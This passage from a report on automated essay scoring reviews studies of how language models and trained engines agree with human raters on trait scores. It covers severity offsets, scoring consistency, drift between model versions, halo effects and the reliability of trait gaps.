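In every row, the model's scores are less spread out than the human ones, which is also common in trained engines. Using a larger model did not help. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama did worse than the 70-billion version on all three sets, and GPT-OSS 120B had an average QWK of 0.10 or less on ELLIPSE, with scores about 1.5 points too low.

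The full rubric improved the overall scores but lowered QWK on every trait except DREsS content. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits impose too many competing requirements at once. Their figures allow a more specific explanation, because the correlation, which shows how well the model ranks the essays, can be calculated from QWK and the averages and spreads of the scores. For cohesion, the correlation was about 0.58 with names only and 0.59 with the full rubric. For the other five ELLIPSE traits, it rose or fell by about 0.06 or less.

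The rubric therefore hardly affected how the model ranked the essays. QWK fell mainly because the rubric made the model score more severely (cohesion and phraseology) or bunch its scores more closely (grammar). Perhaps the model applies a phrase such as "flexible and effective use" more strictly than human raters, who learn from sample essays how loosely to interpret it.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found a similar problem when they tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Including the full marking rubric made none of the three more accurate overall, and it made Gemini clearly worse. These were overall marks, so the problem is not confined to trait scoring. Because a more complete rubric may give worse results, it is worth testing a model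 with and without one on essays with known scores.

### Correcting a model that is too severe

Kucia and colleagues propose a correction, called an offset, that requires people to score only a small sample of essays. For each trait, the school subtracts the model's average score on that sample from the human average, then adds the difference to all the model's scores for that trait.

To find out how many essays this would take, they drew repeated samples and recorded the smallest number at which the estimated error was clearly different from zero. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough and 85 always were. For DREsS content with the full rubric, one part of the collection needed 340 essays, and in the other even 6,508 were too few. The reason is that the number depends on the size of the average error compared with how much errors vary between essays:

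$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{b}\right)^2$$

Here $b$ is the average error and $s$ is the standard deviation of the errors. An error of a full point is obvious, but an error of 0.02 is almost impossible to detect and hardly worth correcting.

Detecting that a model is severe takes fewer essays than measuring how severe it is. For grammar scored from the trait name alone, $s$ is about 0.63, so 25 essays would give the offset a margin of error of about 0.25 points. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 150 essays.

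An offset corrects the average but cannot change the order of the essays. Suppose three essays deserve 2, 3 and 4 for organisation, and a model gives them 2, 1 and 3. Adding one point to each gives 3, 2 and 4. The average is now right, but the first essay still ranks above the second.

By an estimate from the table, a perfect offset would raise Llama 3.1 70B's QWK for grammar from 0.20 to about 0.49, because most of the disagreement came from severity. It would raise QWK for DREsS content only from 0.39 to 0.40. The corrected grammar scores would still have a typical error of 0.63 points (the square root of the average squared error), compared with 0.69 from giving every pupil the average human score. The corrected scores would therefore give little information about an individual pupil's grammar.

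Two studies have tested such corrections on essays not used to calculate them. In a university study, Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 marks out of 100 to Claude's scores, which raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut the average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. They also stretched the marks to match the human spread, because the models marked weak work too high and strong work too low. Stretching raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6, because it magnified the model's mistakes along with the real differences. Neither correction changed the ranking of the assignments.

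Combining the three models did not remove the compression either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated. A school that checks one model's marks against another's may therefore get the same wrong mark from both.

Sunkavalli tested an offset at a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000. The human scores are a rough standard because they came from websites that mark practice essays and do not record who gave each score. Before the offset, one severe model failed 56% of all the essays despite their passing human scores. An offset based on 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but the model then passed 16% that had failing human scores, so about a quarter of the results still disagreed with the human scores. Ten scored essays gave most of the improvement that 100 did, so collecting more would not solve the problem.

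### Results across studies and newer models

Kucia and colleagues left out commercial models such as Claude, but many other studies have tested them. In the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most values were above 0.30, but many were below the usual minimum of 0.70. Results varied almost as much within some studies. In Lee and colleagues' study, for example, averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, instruction and essays.

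Li and colleagues found higher agreement in studies that gave the model a detailed rubric and examples. They could not separate this from other differences between the studies, so Kucia and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence about trait scores. Agreement also tended to be higher on standard public collections than on smaller sets of classroom essays, so a teacher should expect lower agreement than the published figures. Models might have memorised the public essays during training. To check, Sunkavalli asked models to continue essays from ASAP and the Brazilian collection from their openings, and found no sign of memorisation.

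GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the 65 studies, GPT-3.5 in 22, Claude in five and Gemini in three. Only three studies covered primary pupils (third graders, fifth graders and pupils up to grade 6).

*Beyond Holistic Scores* has the clearest trait results for a commercial model among more recent tests. GPT-5.1 scored 357 essays by eighth-graders after receiving the rubric and an example for each level. The researchers merged the six score points into three levels: weak, fair and strong. The table compares GPT-5.1's QWK with that of Ministral-3 8B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and of an engine trained on 1,069 essays from the same task.

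| Trait | GPT-5.1 | Ministral-3 8B | Trained engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Organisation | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Word choice | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Conventions | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The trained engine outperformed GPT-5.1 on every trait. It had the advantage of being able to learn patterns in the ASAP++ scoring from a thousand examples, while GPT-5.1 saw only a few. The results show that a school with many scored essays for a task can do better by training an engine than by instructing GPT-5.1. They cannot be compared with the higher figures for engines such as TAPO, which used the full scale.

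Newer models do not reliably agree with human scores better than older ones do. Mathew and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, along with three generations of Llama, on two ASAP tasks and on university essays from DREsS. For overall scores on the first ASAP task, two human raters agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.72. Agreement with the first rater was 0.30 for Llama 3, 0.15 for Llama 4 and 0.14 for GPT-5 mini. Severity explains part of this low agreement, since GPT-5 mini's correlation with the same rater, which a consistent difference in severity would not lower, was 0.34.

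In Sunkavalli's study, two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, had average QWKs of 0.35 and 0.25 across the five Brazilian traits. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 on trait scores for school essays. These models may be much better, but earlier upgrades had mixed results, which is a reason to test the new models before relying on them.

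### Scoring the same essay again

A general language model can give the same essay different scores on repeated runs. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable next word or part of a word, so repeated answers are nearly identical. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks a less probable one, which may change a score for organisation from 2 to 3. Teachers who use an ordinary chat window usually can't change this setting.

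Early results showed poor consistency. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of university exams, cites one earlier experiment in which 40% to 45% of ChatGPT 3.5's letter grades changed from one run to the next. It also cites a 2026 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfectly consistent at a temperature of 0 and less consistent at higher temperatures.

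Sunkavalli provides the best recent evidence on school writing. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian essays three times at a temperature of 0.7. For nine of them, a single scoring had a consistency of at least 0.80, where 1 would mean that rescoring never changed a score. The other three reached that level with the average of two scorings. These figures are for the total of five traits. A score for one trait is probably less consistent, because chance errors partly cancel out in a total.

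Averaging several scorings by the same model reduces its chance errors but not its consistent ones. In Sunkavalli's data, a model's total varied by chance by about 43 points out of 1,000, which averaging three scorings would cut to about 25. Each model also consistently disagreed with the others about particular essays, typically by about 59 points, and rescoring would not reduce this. The most severe and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, even though all 12 correlated similarly with the human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56).

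Some pupils can get unstable results even when a model's consistency is high. Corsi and colleagues used three models to score 165 university assignments five times at a temperature of 0, and consistency was between 0.97 and nearly 1. Yet for one model, the degree class changed at least once on 13% of assignments, because one mark can change the class of an assignment near a boundary.

Conversely, a model that gives nearly every essay the same score can produce stable scores but an unstable ranking. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), five models scored 67 essays from an Italian master's course three times on four criteria. The researchers rated the models' consistency as weak because the order of the essays changed so much between runs, but they also described the scores as highly consistent. Both descriptions can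 be true. Claude 3.5's totals, for example, averaged 29.1 out of 30 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so tiny changes were enough to reorder the essays.

### When the model changes

Companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may score differently even if the instruction stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays, and in every pair the average score shifted by more than chance could explain.

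| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn and 4.6 in the spring, a class whose writing had not changed would seem to have lost 133 points, or about 27 on each trait, where one step on the scale is 40 points. This drop is about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores, and anyone who did not know about the update could blame the teaching.

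Rewording the instruction may not remove a gap between model versions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 5.5 as reviewers of 24 research papers. When told that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 92% of the 24 papers and Opus 5.5 only 12%. Reviewing research is a different task from scoring school essays, but the result shows that two versions can differ widely even when the instruction includes an expected acceptance rate.

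A school can reduce the risk by choosing a service that lets it stay on a fixed version, but only until the company withdraws that version, as happened to Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study. The school should therefore keep a set of human-scored essays and have the model rescore them at regular intervals. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the 19-point change needed about 100. On average, calculating a new offset from 100 essays after each update removed the false decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, usually to within 13 points.

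## Testing whether the traits are separate measurements

An engine can agree well with human scores on every trait without measuring the traits separately. The engine TAPO reached a QWK of 0.76 for content on the ASAP++ essays, and human scores for content and organisation in that collection correlate at 0.854. If a developer replaced TAPO's organisation scores with copies of its content scores, pupils would get no extra information from the second score. Yet by a rough calculation, the copies would correlate with the human organisation scores at 0.76 × 0.854, or about 0.65. Three earlier engines trained on real organisation scores did no better than that.

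To find out whether trait scores measure different things, evaluators have to compare the scores for different traits with each other.

### Halo and real links between skills

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that people who rate someone on several qualities tend to let a general opinion colour every rating. He called this "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole". *Procedures in employment psychology* gives some of his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with those for character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be that closely related, so the judge's opinion of each cadet probably produced much of the correlation between them.

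Correlations between essay traits are harder to interpret because writing skills are themselves correlated. A pupil who reads a lot picks up vocabulary, spelling and a sense of how an argument develops. If content and conventions scores correlate at 0.7, that may partly reflect a real link between the skills as well as a halo effect.

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, tested for halo effects by having different people score different traits. They used 2,000 essays on a seventh-grade writing task, scored from 0 to 3 on development of ideas, organisation, voice and conventions. Four groups of about 40 raters scored one trait per group, and a fifth group scored all four. Two raters from each group read every essay, and the researchers added the two raters' scores together.

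| Traits | Correlation, different raters for each trait | Correlation, same raters for all traits |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Having the same raters score every trait raised the average correlation between traits from 0.54 to 0.67. Development scores from raters who scored only that trait had a correlation of only 0.61 with those from raters who scored every trait. Two different traits scored by the same people were therefore more alike, on average, than one trait scored by different people. The usual agreement figures did not reveal this, since raters who scored only development agreed exactly on 61% of essays and those who scored every trait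 agreed on 60%.

Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and the groups differed in age. But all the raters trained on the same essays and had to pass the same kind of test, and the age difference would not obviously produce this pattern.

Halo explained only part of the correlation between traits. Random errors lower correlations, and after Lai and colleagues corrected for them, scores from separate raters still correlated at 0.82 between development and organisation and at 0.99 between organisation and voice. They concluded that the essays supported at most two distinct scores, one for conventions and one for everything else, and even these correlated at 0.85.

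Another of their statistical models gave much lower correlations between the traits, including −0.11 for development and conventions. It estimated a separate factor for each way of scoring, in order to remove halo. The factor was strong even for raters who scored a single trait and so could not carry an impression from one trait score to the next, a result Lai and colleagues found odd. The factor probably includes real differences in general writing ability. If so, the model removed a real link between the traits along with the halo.

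### Why the ASAP traits are so closely related

The correlations in ASAP++ are higher still. Li and Ng found that every pair of scores correlated at 0.6 or more, and 18 pairs at 0.8 or more. Content and adherence to the task had the highest correlation, 0.913, and sentence fluency and conventions had the second highest, 0.893.

Most of the traits also correlate more strongly with each other than with the overall score. Conventions correlates at 0.893 with sentence fluency but only 0.600 with the overall score, and content correlates at 0.852 with word choice but 0.697 with the overall score. This is strange, because a score that sums up an essay should correlate strongly with all of its trait scores.

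One possible reason is that different people gave the trait scores and the overall scores in tasks 1 to 6. A halo effect in one annotator's scoring of an essay's traits would make the trait scores more alike but would not affect the overall score.

The other possible reason is that each correlation covers several writing tasks with different scales. *PsyScore* shows that overall scores run from 0 to 3 on some tasks and from 0 to 60 on another. Combining such tasks can make two traits correlate even if they are unrelated within each task. Suppose both traits have a standard deviation of 1 within each task, and both average 2 points on a task with a short scale and 4 points on a task with a longer one. If the tasks have the same number of essays, the combined scores correlate at 0.5. Combining tasks can also weaken the correlation between a trait and the overall score, if the overall scale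 grows much more than the trait scale from one task to another.

Tasks 3 to 6 help to separate these explanations. Only these four tasks are scored for adherence to the task, language and narrativity, and their trait scores and overall scores both run from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 4. Combining the tasks should therefore affect the correlations between traits in much the same way as the correlations with the overall score. Yet the three traits correlate with each other at 0.78 to 0.86 and with the overall score at only 0.64 to 0.71. The difference in raters explains this gap better than the difference in scales.

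ICLE++ supports the same conclusion. The same annotators scored the traits and then the overall quality, all on a scale from 1 to 4. In Li and Ng's figures, the correlation averages 0.58 between a trait and the overall score and 0.45 between two traits, the reverse of the ASAP++ pattern.

Combining tasks may still have raised the ASAP++ trait correlations a little. Style and voice are each scored on only one task, so their correlations with other traits don't mix scales. These correlations range from 0.66 to 0.86 and average 0.77, compared with an average of 0.83 for the remaining pairs. The comparison is not exact, because two raters scored the tasks that include style and voice. Do and colleagues found similar patterns when they separately analyzed groups of tasks that share the same traits. The high correlations in ASAP++ therefore do not come mainly from mixing scales.

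Style and voice are also the only traits that correlate above 0.8 with the overall score, which on those two tasks is calculated from the trait scores.

### Essay length and the wording of the rubric

The traits in ICLE++ may be more distinct partly because its essays are nearly all similar in length. Where length varies, it can affect every trait score at once. *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) examined 465 essays on each of two tasks from TOEFL, an English test taken mainly by university applicants. Human raters had scored the essays for development, organisation, vocabulary, sentence construction, grammar and mechanics. The researchers analysed each task separately, so differences between tasks could not inflate the results.

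Scores on the six traits correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.89. Essay length in words correlated with the development score at 0.88, and with the mechanics score at 0.60 on one task and 0.67 on the other. When the researchers statistically removed the effect of length, the correlations for nearly all pairs of traits fell to between 0.15 and 0.50. The exception was the pair of sentence construction and grammar, at 0.67 and 0.69.

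This means that a word count could measure much of what the traits had in common. It does not show that the raters simply rewarded length, because developing an idea takes words, so removing the effect of length also removes some of the real differences in development.

A rubric can also raise the correlation between trait scores, as the Texas rule about zeros does. Suppose 90 of 100 essays score 1, 2 or 3 for ideas and 0, 1 or 2 for conventions, with no relationship between the two. If the other ten get 0 for ideas, and therefore 0 for conventions, the correlation across all 100 essays rises from zero to 0.22. If 20 of the 100 essays got these zeros, it would be 0.35. An evaluator can check for this effect by leaving out the essays the rule applied to and recalculating the correlation.

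Overlapping definitions also make trait scores similar, even when no explicit rule links them. An essay that ignores the question can hardly have relevant content, so scores for content and adherence to the task are bound to be close. ASAP's style trait covers both word choice and sentence flow, which are separate traits in other tasks in the collection.

### How reliable is the gap between two traits?

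A teacher who tells a pupil that grammar is their weak point is relying on the gap between two trait scores, and that gap includes the errors in both.

Suppose two traits have the same spread, and the errors in their scores are unrelated. The reliability of the gap is then:

$$r_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\bar{r} - r_{xy}}{1 - r_{xy}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reliability of the two trait scores and $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between them. If both scores have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.50, the gap between them has a reliability of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. If they correlate at 0.70, the reliability falls to 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. As two traits become more alike, the real gaps between them shrink, but the errors stay the same size.

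Suppose a pupil's grammar score is one standard deviation further below their content score than is usual in the class. With a reliability of 0.33, the best estimate of the real extra gap is a third of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, there is nearly one chance in five that the pupil's grammar is not unusually weak. With a reliability of 0.60, the chance is about one in nine. A reliability of 0.33 is enough to justify checking the grammar in the pupil's next essay, but not a term of grammar exercises.

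The gap between two trait scores is much less reliable for some pairs of traits than for others. The table shows each pair's correlation on the first TOEFL task and the reliability of its gap, calculated from the variances that Lee and colleagues published. Two raters scored each essay.

| Traits compared | Correlation | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.84 | 0.05 |
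| Sentence construction and grammar | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Development and grammar | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Development and mechanics | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The gap between the development and organisation scores is almost entirely error, even though each score has a reliability above 0.80. Telling one of these writers that their ideas were better than their organisation would have been close to guessing. These figures also overstate reliability, because the researchers kept the pair of raters who agreed best, and because each figure describes a single essay and so does not include variation between essays by the same writer.

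For sentence construction and grammar, the formula gives a reliability slightly below zero, which is impossible, because it counts shared rater error as real similarity between the skills. A rater who scored sentence construction too high tended to score grammar too high as well, and the errors correlated at about 0.45. The figure of 0.40 in that row comes from a calculation that allows for this shared error. It is higher because an error that raises both scores equally disappears when one is subtracted from the other.

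Halo can also be more harmful, when a rater moves each trait score towards an overall impression. This shrinks the real gap between traits in the scores but leaves the random errors unchanged. A pupil with uneven skills then appears to have even ones, and no correction can recover the lost difference from that rater's scores.

The formula can also give too high a figure if the reliability put into it comes from running the same machine twice. If a machine's scores have a consistency of 0.99 and its content and grammar scores correlate at 0.95, the formula gives 0.80. The machine would produce nearly the same gaps between the two scores each time, but those gaps might come entirely from how it calculates scores rather than from differences in the students' writing.

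A more direct check is to compare the gaps between pupils' trait scores from the machine with the same gaps in human scores. Suppose a machine's scores correlate at 0.70 with human scores for content, and also for grammar. The human scores for the two traits correlate with each other at 0.80, the machine's at 0.95, and each machine score correlates at 0.68 with the human score for the other trait. The machine's gaps then correlate with the human gaps at only 0.20. An evaluator who looked at each trait separately would see two acceptable correlations and miss that the machine's scores barely indicate which pupils are weaker at grammar than at content.

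### Does a trait score add anything to the total?

Testing companies face the same problem when they report a subscore for each part of a test. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a now widely used check that compares two estimates of a pupil's true subscore, one from the observed subscore and one from the total test score. If the total gives the better estimate, the subscore is not worth reporting.

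A total score can predict a student's grammar skill better than the grammar score does. The total rests on more evidence, so its random errors are smaller. If grammar also rises and falls closely with the other traits, that advantage can outweigh the drawback of including other skills in the total.

The test uses PRMSE, the measure introduced earlier for comparing machine scores with true scores. For the subscore, PRMSE is the same as its reliability. For the total, it is the squared correlation between the total and the true subscore:

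$$\text{the subscore adds value if} \quad r_{ss} > \text{Corr}(T_s, X)^2$$

Here $r_{ss}$ is the reliability of the subscore, $T_s$ is the true subscore and $X$ is the total. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives examples from an exam for doctors in training. One subscore had a reliability of 0.86, while the total had a PRMSE of 0.44 for the same skill, so the subscore was well worth reporting. Another subscore had a reliability of 0.59, while the total had a PRMSE of 0.68, so the total was a better guide to that skill.

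*Module 32 Subscores I* (2025), a teaching guide, shows that several testing programmes have reported subscores of inadequate quality.

The test can be applied to human trait scores using the variances from the TOEFL essays. The total in this table is the sum of the six trait scores.

| Trait | Task 1: trait's own score | Task 1: total | Task 2: trait's own score | Task 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
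| Development | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Organisation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Vocabulary | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Sentence construction | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Grammar | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mechanics | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Only mechanics passes on both tasks. Its scores are among the less reliable, but it passes because it has less in common with the other traits. Grammar fails on both tasks, so the total score was a better guide to a writer's grammar than the grammar score. Vocabulary passes narrowly on the second task, but a difference of 0.01 from 465 essays could easily be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores this kind of uncertainty, and *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to add a significance test.

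If a grammar score fails Haberman's test, the essay does not contain enough independent evidence about grammar to support a separate report. This does not mean that a teacher should estimate grammar from the total instead, because every pupil with the same total would then get the same grammar score, and the estimates would not show any pupil's particular weaknesses.

Machine scores have done better on a version of the test. In *Automated Trait Scores for TOEFL Writing Tasks*, Attali and Sinharay (2015) used e-rater to score two essays by each test-taker on four traits: word choice, grammatical conventions, fluency and organisation, and content. They checked whether a trait score on one essay was better predicted by the same trait score on the other essay or by e-rater's total score for that other essay. The results supported reporting the trait scores.

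One likely reason for the difference is that e-rater calculates each trait from its own measured features, so a general impression cannot carry over from one trait to another. The test is also demanding because the trait has to show up again in a second essay on a different task. But e-rater measured both essays, so an organisation score that depended mostly on the number of paragraphs would still pass if some writers always used more paragraphs than others. The result shows that e-rater measures several stable features of how people write, but not that these features are what a rubric means by organisation or content.

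Deane, Yan and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence for younger writers in *Modeling Writing Traits in a Formative Essay Corpus*. Their model of writing traits, built from essays in Criterion, ETS's online practice service, fitted essays from fourth grade to college reasonably well. When the same pupils wrote another essay, many of the traits were about as reliable as e-rater's overall score.

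### Halo in language models

A general language model can produce halo by writing its scores in sequence, because each score can affect the ones that follow. This may be why scoring each trait in a separate request roughly halved the halo in Sunkavalli's tests. Separate requests cannot remove halo completely, because the model still reads the whole essay each time and poor spelling can affect how it judges the argument.

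Lower correlations between traits do not by themselves show that scoring has improved, since a model that gave random scores would show no halo. An evaluator who tries scoring each trait in a separate request should therefore check that agreement with human scores on each trait has not fallen. Ideally, those human scores would come from a different rater for each trait, because a model that reproduces the correlations in ordinary human scores may be reproducing the raters' halo.

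### Ways to get more distinct scores

Using different raters for each trait is the best-tested remedy. Besides lowering the correlations between traits, it made raters slightly more consistent in Lai and colleagues' study. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.55 when each rater scored only one trait, compared with 0.39 to 0.49 when each scored all four. The drawback is that scoring four traits this way takes four times as many readings.

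Even then, two raters per trait may be too few. Feinberg and Wainer offer a quick way to estimate whether a subscore will pass Haberman's test:

$$\text{value-added ratio} = 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the reliability of the subscore and $r_2$ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for random error. A ratio above 1 means the subscore adds value. In Lai and colleagues' study, the sum of two raters' conventions scores had a reliability of about 0.71, and conventions correlated at 0.85 with the rest, which gives a ratio of 0.94. To reach 1, the reliability would have to be about 0.82, which would take four raters for conventions alone. The equation comes from simulated tests, so it is only a rough guide for essays.

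Another approach is to split broad traits into narrower ones. Li and Ng describe an ICLE++ essay arguing that prisons should not be abolished, which scored 4 out of 4 for thesis clarity but only 2 for persuasiveness because it offered a single weak argument. A pupil could use these scores to see that the argument needs work but the clarity of the thesis does not.

*Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested narrower scores on 225 responses to 45 middle-school writing tasks. Four English specialists scored two traits and four subtraits of each, and every response was read twice. GPT-4o mini then scored every subtrait ten times, using a short rubric and no scored examples.

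| Score | QWK, two humans | QWK, model and human |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose and organisation (trait)** | 0.34 | |
| Introduction | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Conclusion | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Paragraph organisation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Cohesion and transitions | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| **Evidence and elaboration (trait)** | 0.54 | |
| Facts and quotations | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Explanation of main points | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Formal style | 0.46 | 0.33 |
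| Subject vocabulary | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The specialists agreed much more closely on whether a response had a proper introduction or conclusion than on its overall organisation. A reader can judge an introduction without knowing much about the question, but other subtraits depend on the task and the texts pupils had read. The specialists worked through a mixture of tasks on software that did not show the question beside the response, which may have lowered agreement on those subtraits and on the traits themselves.

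On every subtrait, the model's scores agreed with a human's less well than the humans' scores agreed with each other. The model rarely gave the lowest or highest score, and it gave 0 to only 9% of the responses that a human had given 0 for the introduction. Its scores hardly changed between runs, so repeating the scoring would not have helped. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues consider such scores useful for low-stakes feedback but not for high-stakes tests.

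Narrower scores need the same checks as broad ones. The average of the four subtrait scores correlated at 0.72 with the score for purpose and organisation and at 0.77 with the score for evidence and elaboration. This shows that the subtrait scores are related to the broader trait scores, but a report with eight scores allows 28 comparisons between pairs, and the difference in each pair could be mostly error.

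A testing programme can also improve an unreliable trait score by combining it with the scores for the other traits, a method called augmentation that Attali and Sinharay included in their study. If a pupil's organisation score is low and all their other scores are high, augmentation raises the organisation score. Augmentation usually reduces the error in each score, but it also flattens profiles, so it is of little use to a teacher looking for a pupil's weak point.

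It may make more sense to report separate trait scores only for pupils whose profiles are clearly uneven. In the TOEFL essays, Lee and colleagues found that 13% of writers on one task and 11% on the other had scores that did not fit a single level of ability. On both tasks, one group of these writers had strong ideas and vocabulary but weak mechanics. Some of the others probably had odd profiles by chance, so teachers would need a second essay before telling any of them about a weakness.

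More essays help with every kind of gap. If the gap between two traits has a reliability of 0.33 from one essay, the average gap over $n$ essays has a reliability of:

$$\frac{0.33\,n}{1 + 0.33\,(n-1)}$$

That gives 0.50 for two essays, 0.67 for four and 0.80 for eight. The starting figure must measure how well the gap in one essay predicts the gap in another, which is likely to be lower than the agreement between two people reading the same essay. Page's spelling counts, for example, varied a good deal between two essays by the same pupil. A teacher can therefore judge whether grammar is a pupil's weak point far better from a year's essays than from a one-essay test.

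## Testing what in the essay moves each score

Trait scores can be distinct and still depend on the wrong features of an essay. Suppose an engine bases organisation on the number of paragraphs and content on the number of words. The two scores will differ for many pupils, and both may agree fairly well with human scores, but neither will measure the order or quality of the ideas. Evaluators can check for this by comparing scores with simple counts, editing essays to see which scores change, and examining any explanations the engine produces.

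### A stand-in for every trait

Each trait has its own version of Page's "proxes", the countable features that stand in for the qualities readers care about.

| Trait | Common stand-in | Why it predicts human scores | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of ideas | Number of words, or of sentences in a paragraph | Developing an idea takes words | The pupil repeats a point |
| Organisation | Linking words | Writers who order their points often signal the order | The linked points do not follow from each other |
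| Style or word choice | Rare words | Strong writers tend to know more words | The rare word is the wrong one |
| Content | Words from the source text or from high-scoring essays | Relevant answers share a vocabulary | The pupil copies phrases without understanding them |
| Conventions | Errors that a grammar checker finds | Weak writers make more errors | The checker misses errors or flags correct sentences |

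The version of e-rater that Powers and colleagues tested in 2000 used several of these. It treated phrases such as "in conclusion" as signs of organisation. For content, it compared an essay's vocabulary with that of essays people had already scored, first for the whole essay and then for each argument within it. ETS kept only features that predicted human scores and corresponded to something raters were trained to consider. That rule excludes absurd features but allows linking words. The essay on school hours has few linking words, and adding more would still leave the fact about teenagers' sleep in the wrong place.

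Even the score for conventions, which looks like the easiest trait to count, can be wrong. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), Les Perelman, a longstanding critic of machine scoring, describes running 5,000 words by Noam Chomsky through e-rater's grammar checker. It flagged 62 errors, none of them real by his account. He also cites a study of 42 papers by English learners, in which instructors found 118 missing or unnecessary articles ("a" or "the"). E-rater flagged 76, but 31 of those flags were wrong, so it caught at most 45. Current software may do much better, but a conventions score still depends on which errors the program can detect.

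A feature that stands in for writing quality can work well as long as pupils write as they normally would. Perelman's main worry is that teachers will teach whatever raises scores, such as long sentences and obscure words. Pupils would then use these features more without writing any better, and a figure for agreement between machine and human scores from before the change would no longer apply.

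Neural engines and general language models can come to rely on stand-ins too, but evaluators have to test for them from outside.

### Scores that follow length

The simplest test is to correlate scores with the number of words in the essay. Kucia and colleagues did this for the human scores in their three collections and for the scores from Llama 3.1 70B.

| Collection | Human scores and length | Model scores and length |
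|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (overall score) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (traits) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (traits) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Overall human scores on ASAP 2.0 correlated more strongly with essay length than the model's scores did. Kucia and colleagues infer that the model kept more strictly to the rubric and avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. They may be right, but a low correlation with length isn't enough to show better scoring, since random scores would have a correlation of zero. The averages and spreads in the same study imply that the model's scores correlated with the human scores at only about 0.61, which is lower than the correlation between word count and the human scores. These correlations cannot show whether the raters rewarded length or the longer essays really were better.

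A sharper test is whether the machine gives higher scores to longer essays when the human score is the same. A partial correlation estimates this:

$$r_{ML\cdot H} = \frac{r_{ML} - r_{MH}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MH}^2)(1-r_{HL}^2)}}$$

Here $M$ is the machine's score, $H$ the human score and $L$ the length. For ASAP 2.0 the result is about 0.06, so length explains almost none of the difference between the machine's scores and the human scores. For ELLIPSE it is about 0.28. Errors in the human scores would raise the result a little even for a perfect machine, but the human scores in ELLIPSE are so weakly related to length that such errors cannot explain much of the 0.28. ELLIPSE has no trait for developing ideas, so there is little reason for longer essays to score higher.

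Kucia and colleagues give one figure per collection of essays for the link between score and length. Anyone checking a scoring engine for a school should calculate this figure separately for each trait, because a link with length that is reasonable for development is suspicious for spelling.

### Changing one thing at a time

An evaluator can test what moves a score by changing only one aspect of an essay and having the machine score both versions. Unlike a correlation, this can show whether the score depends on length itself or on something that goes with length.

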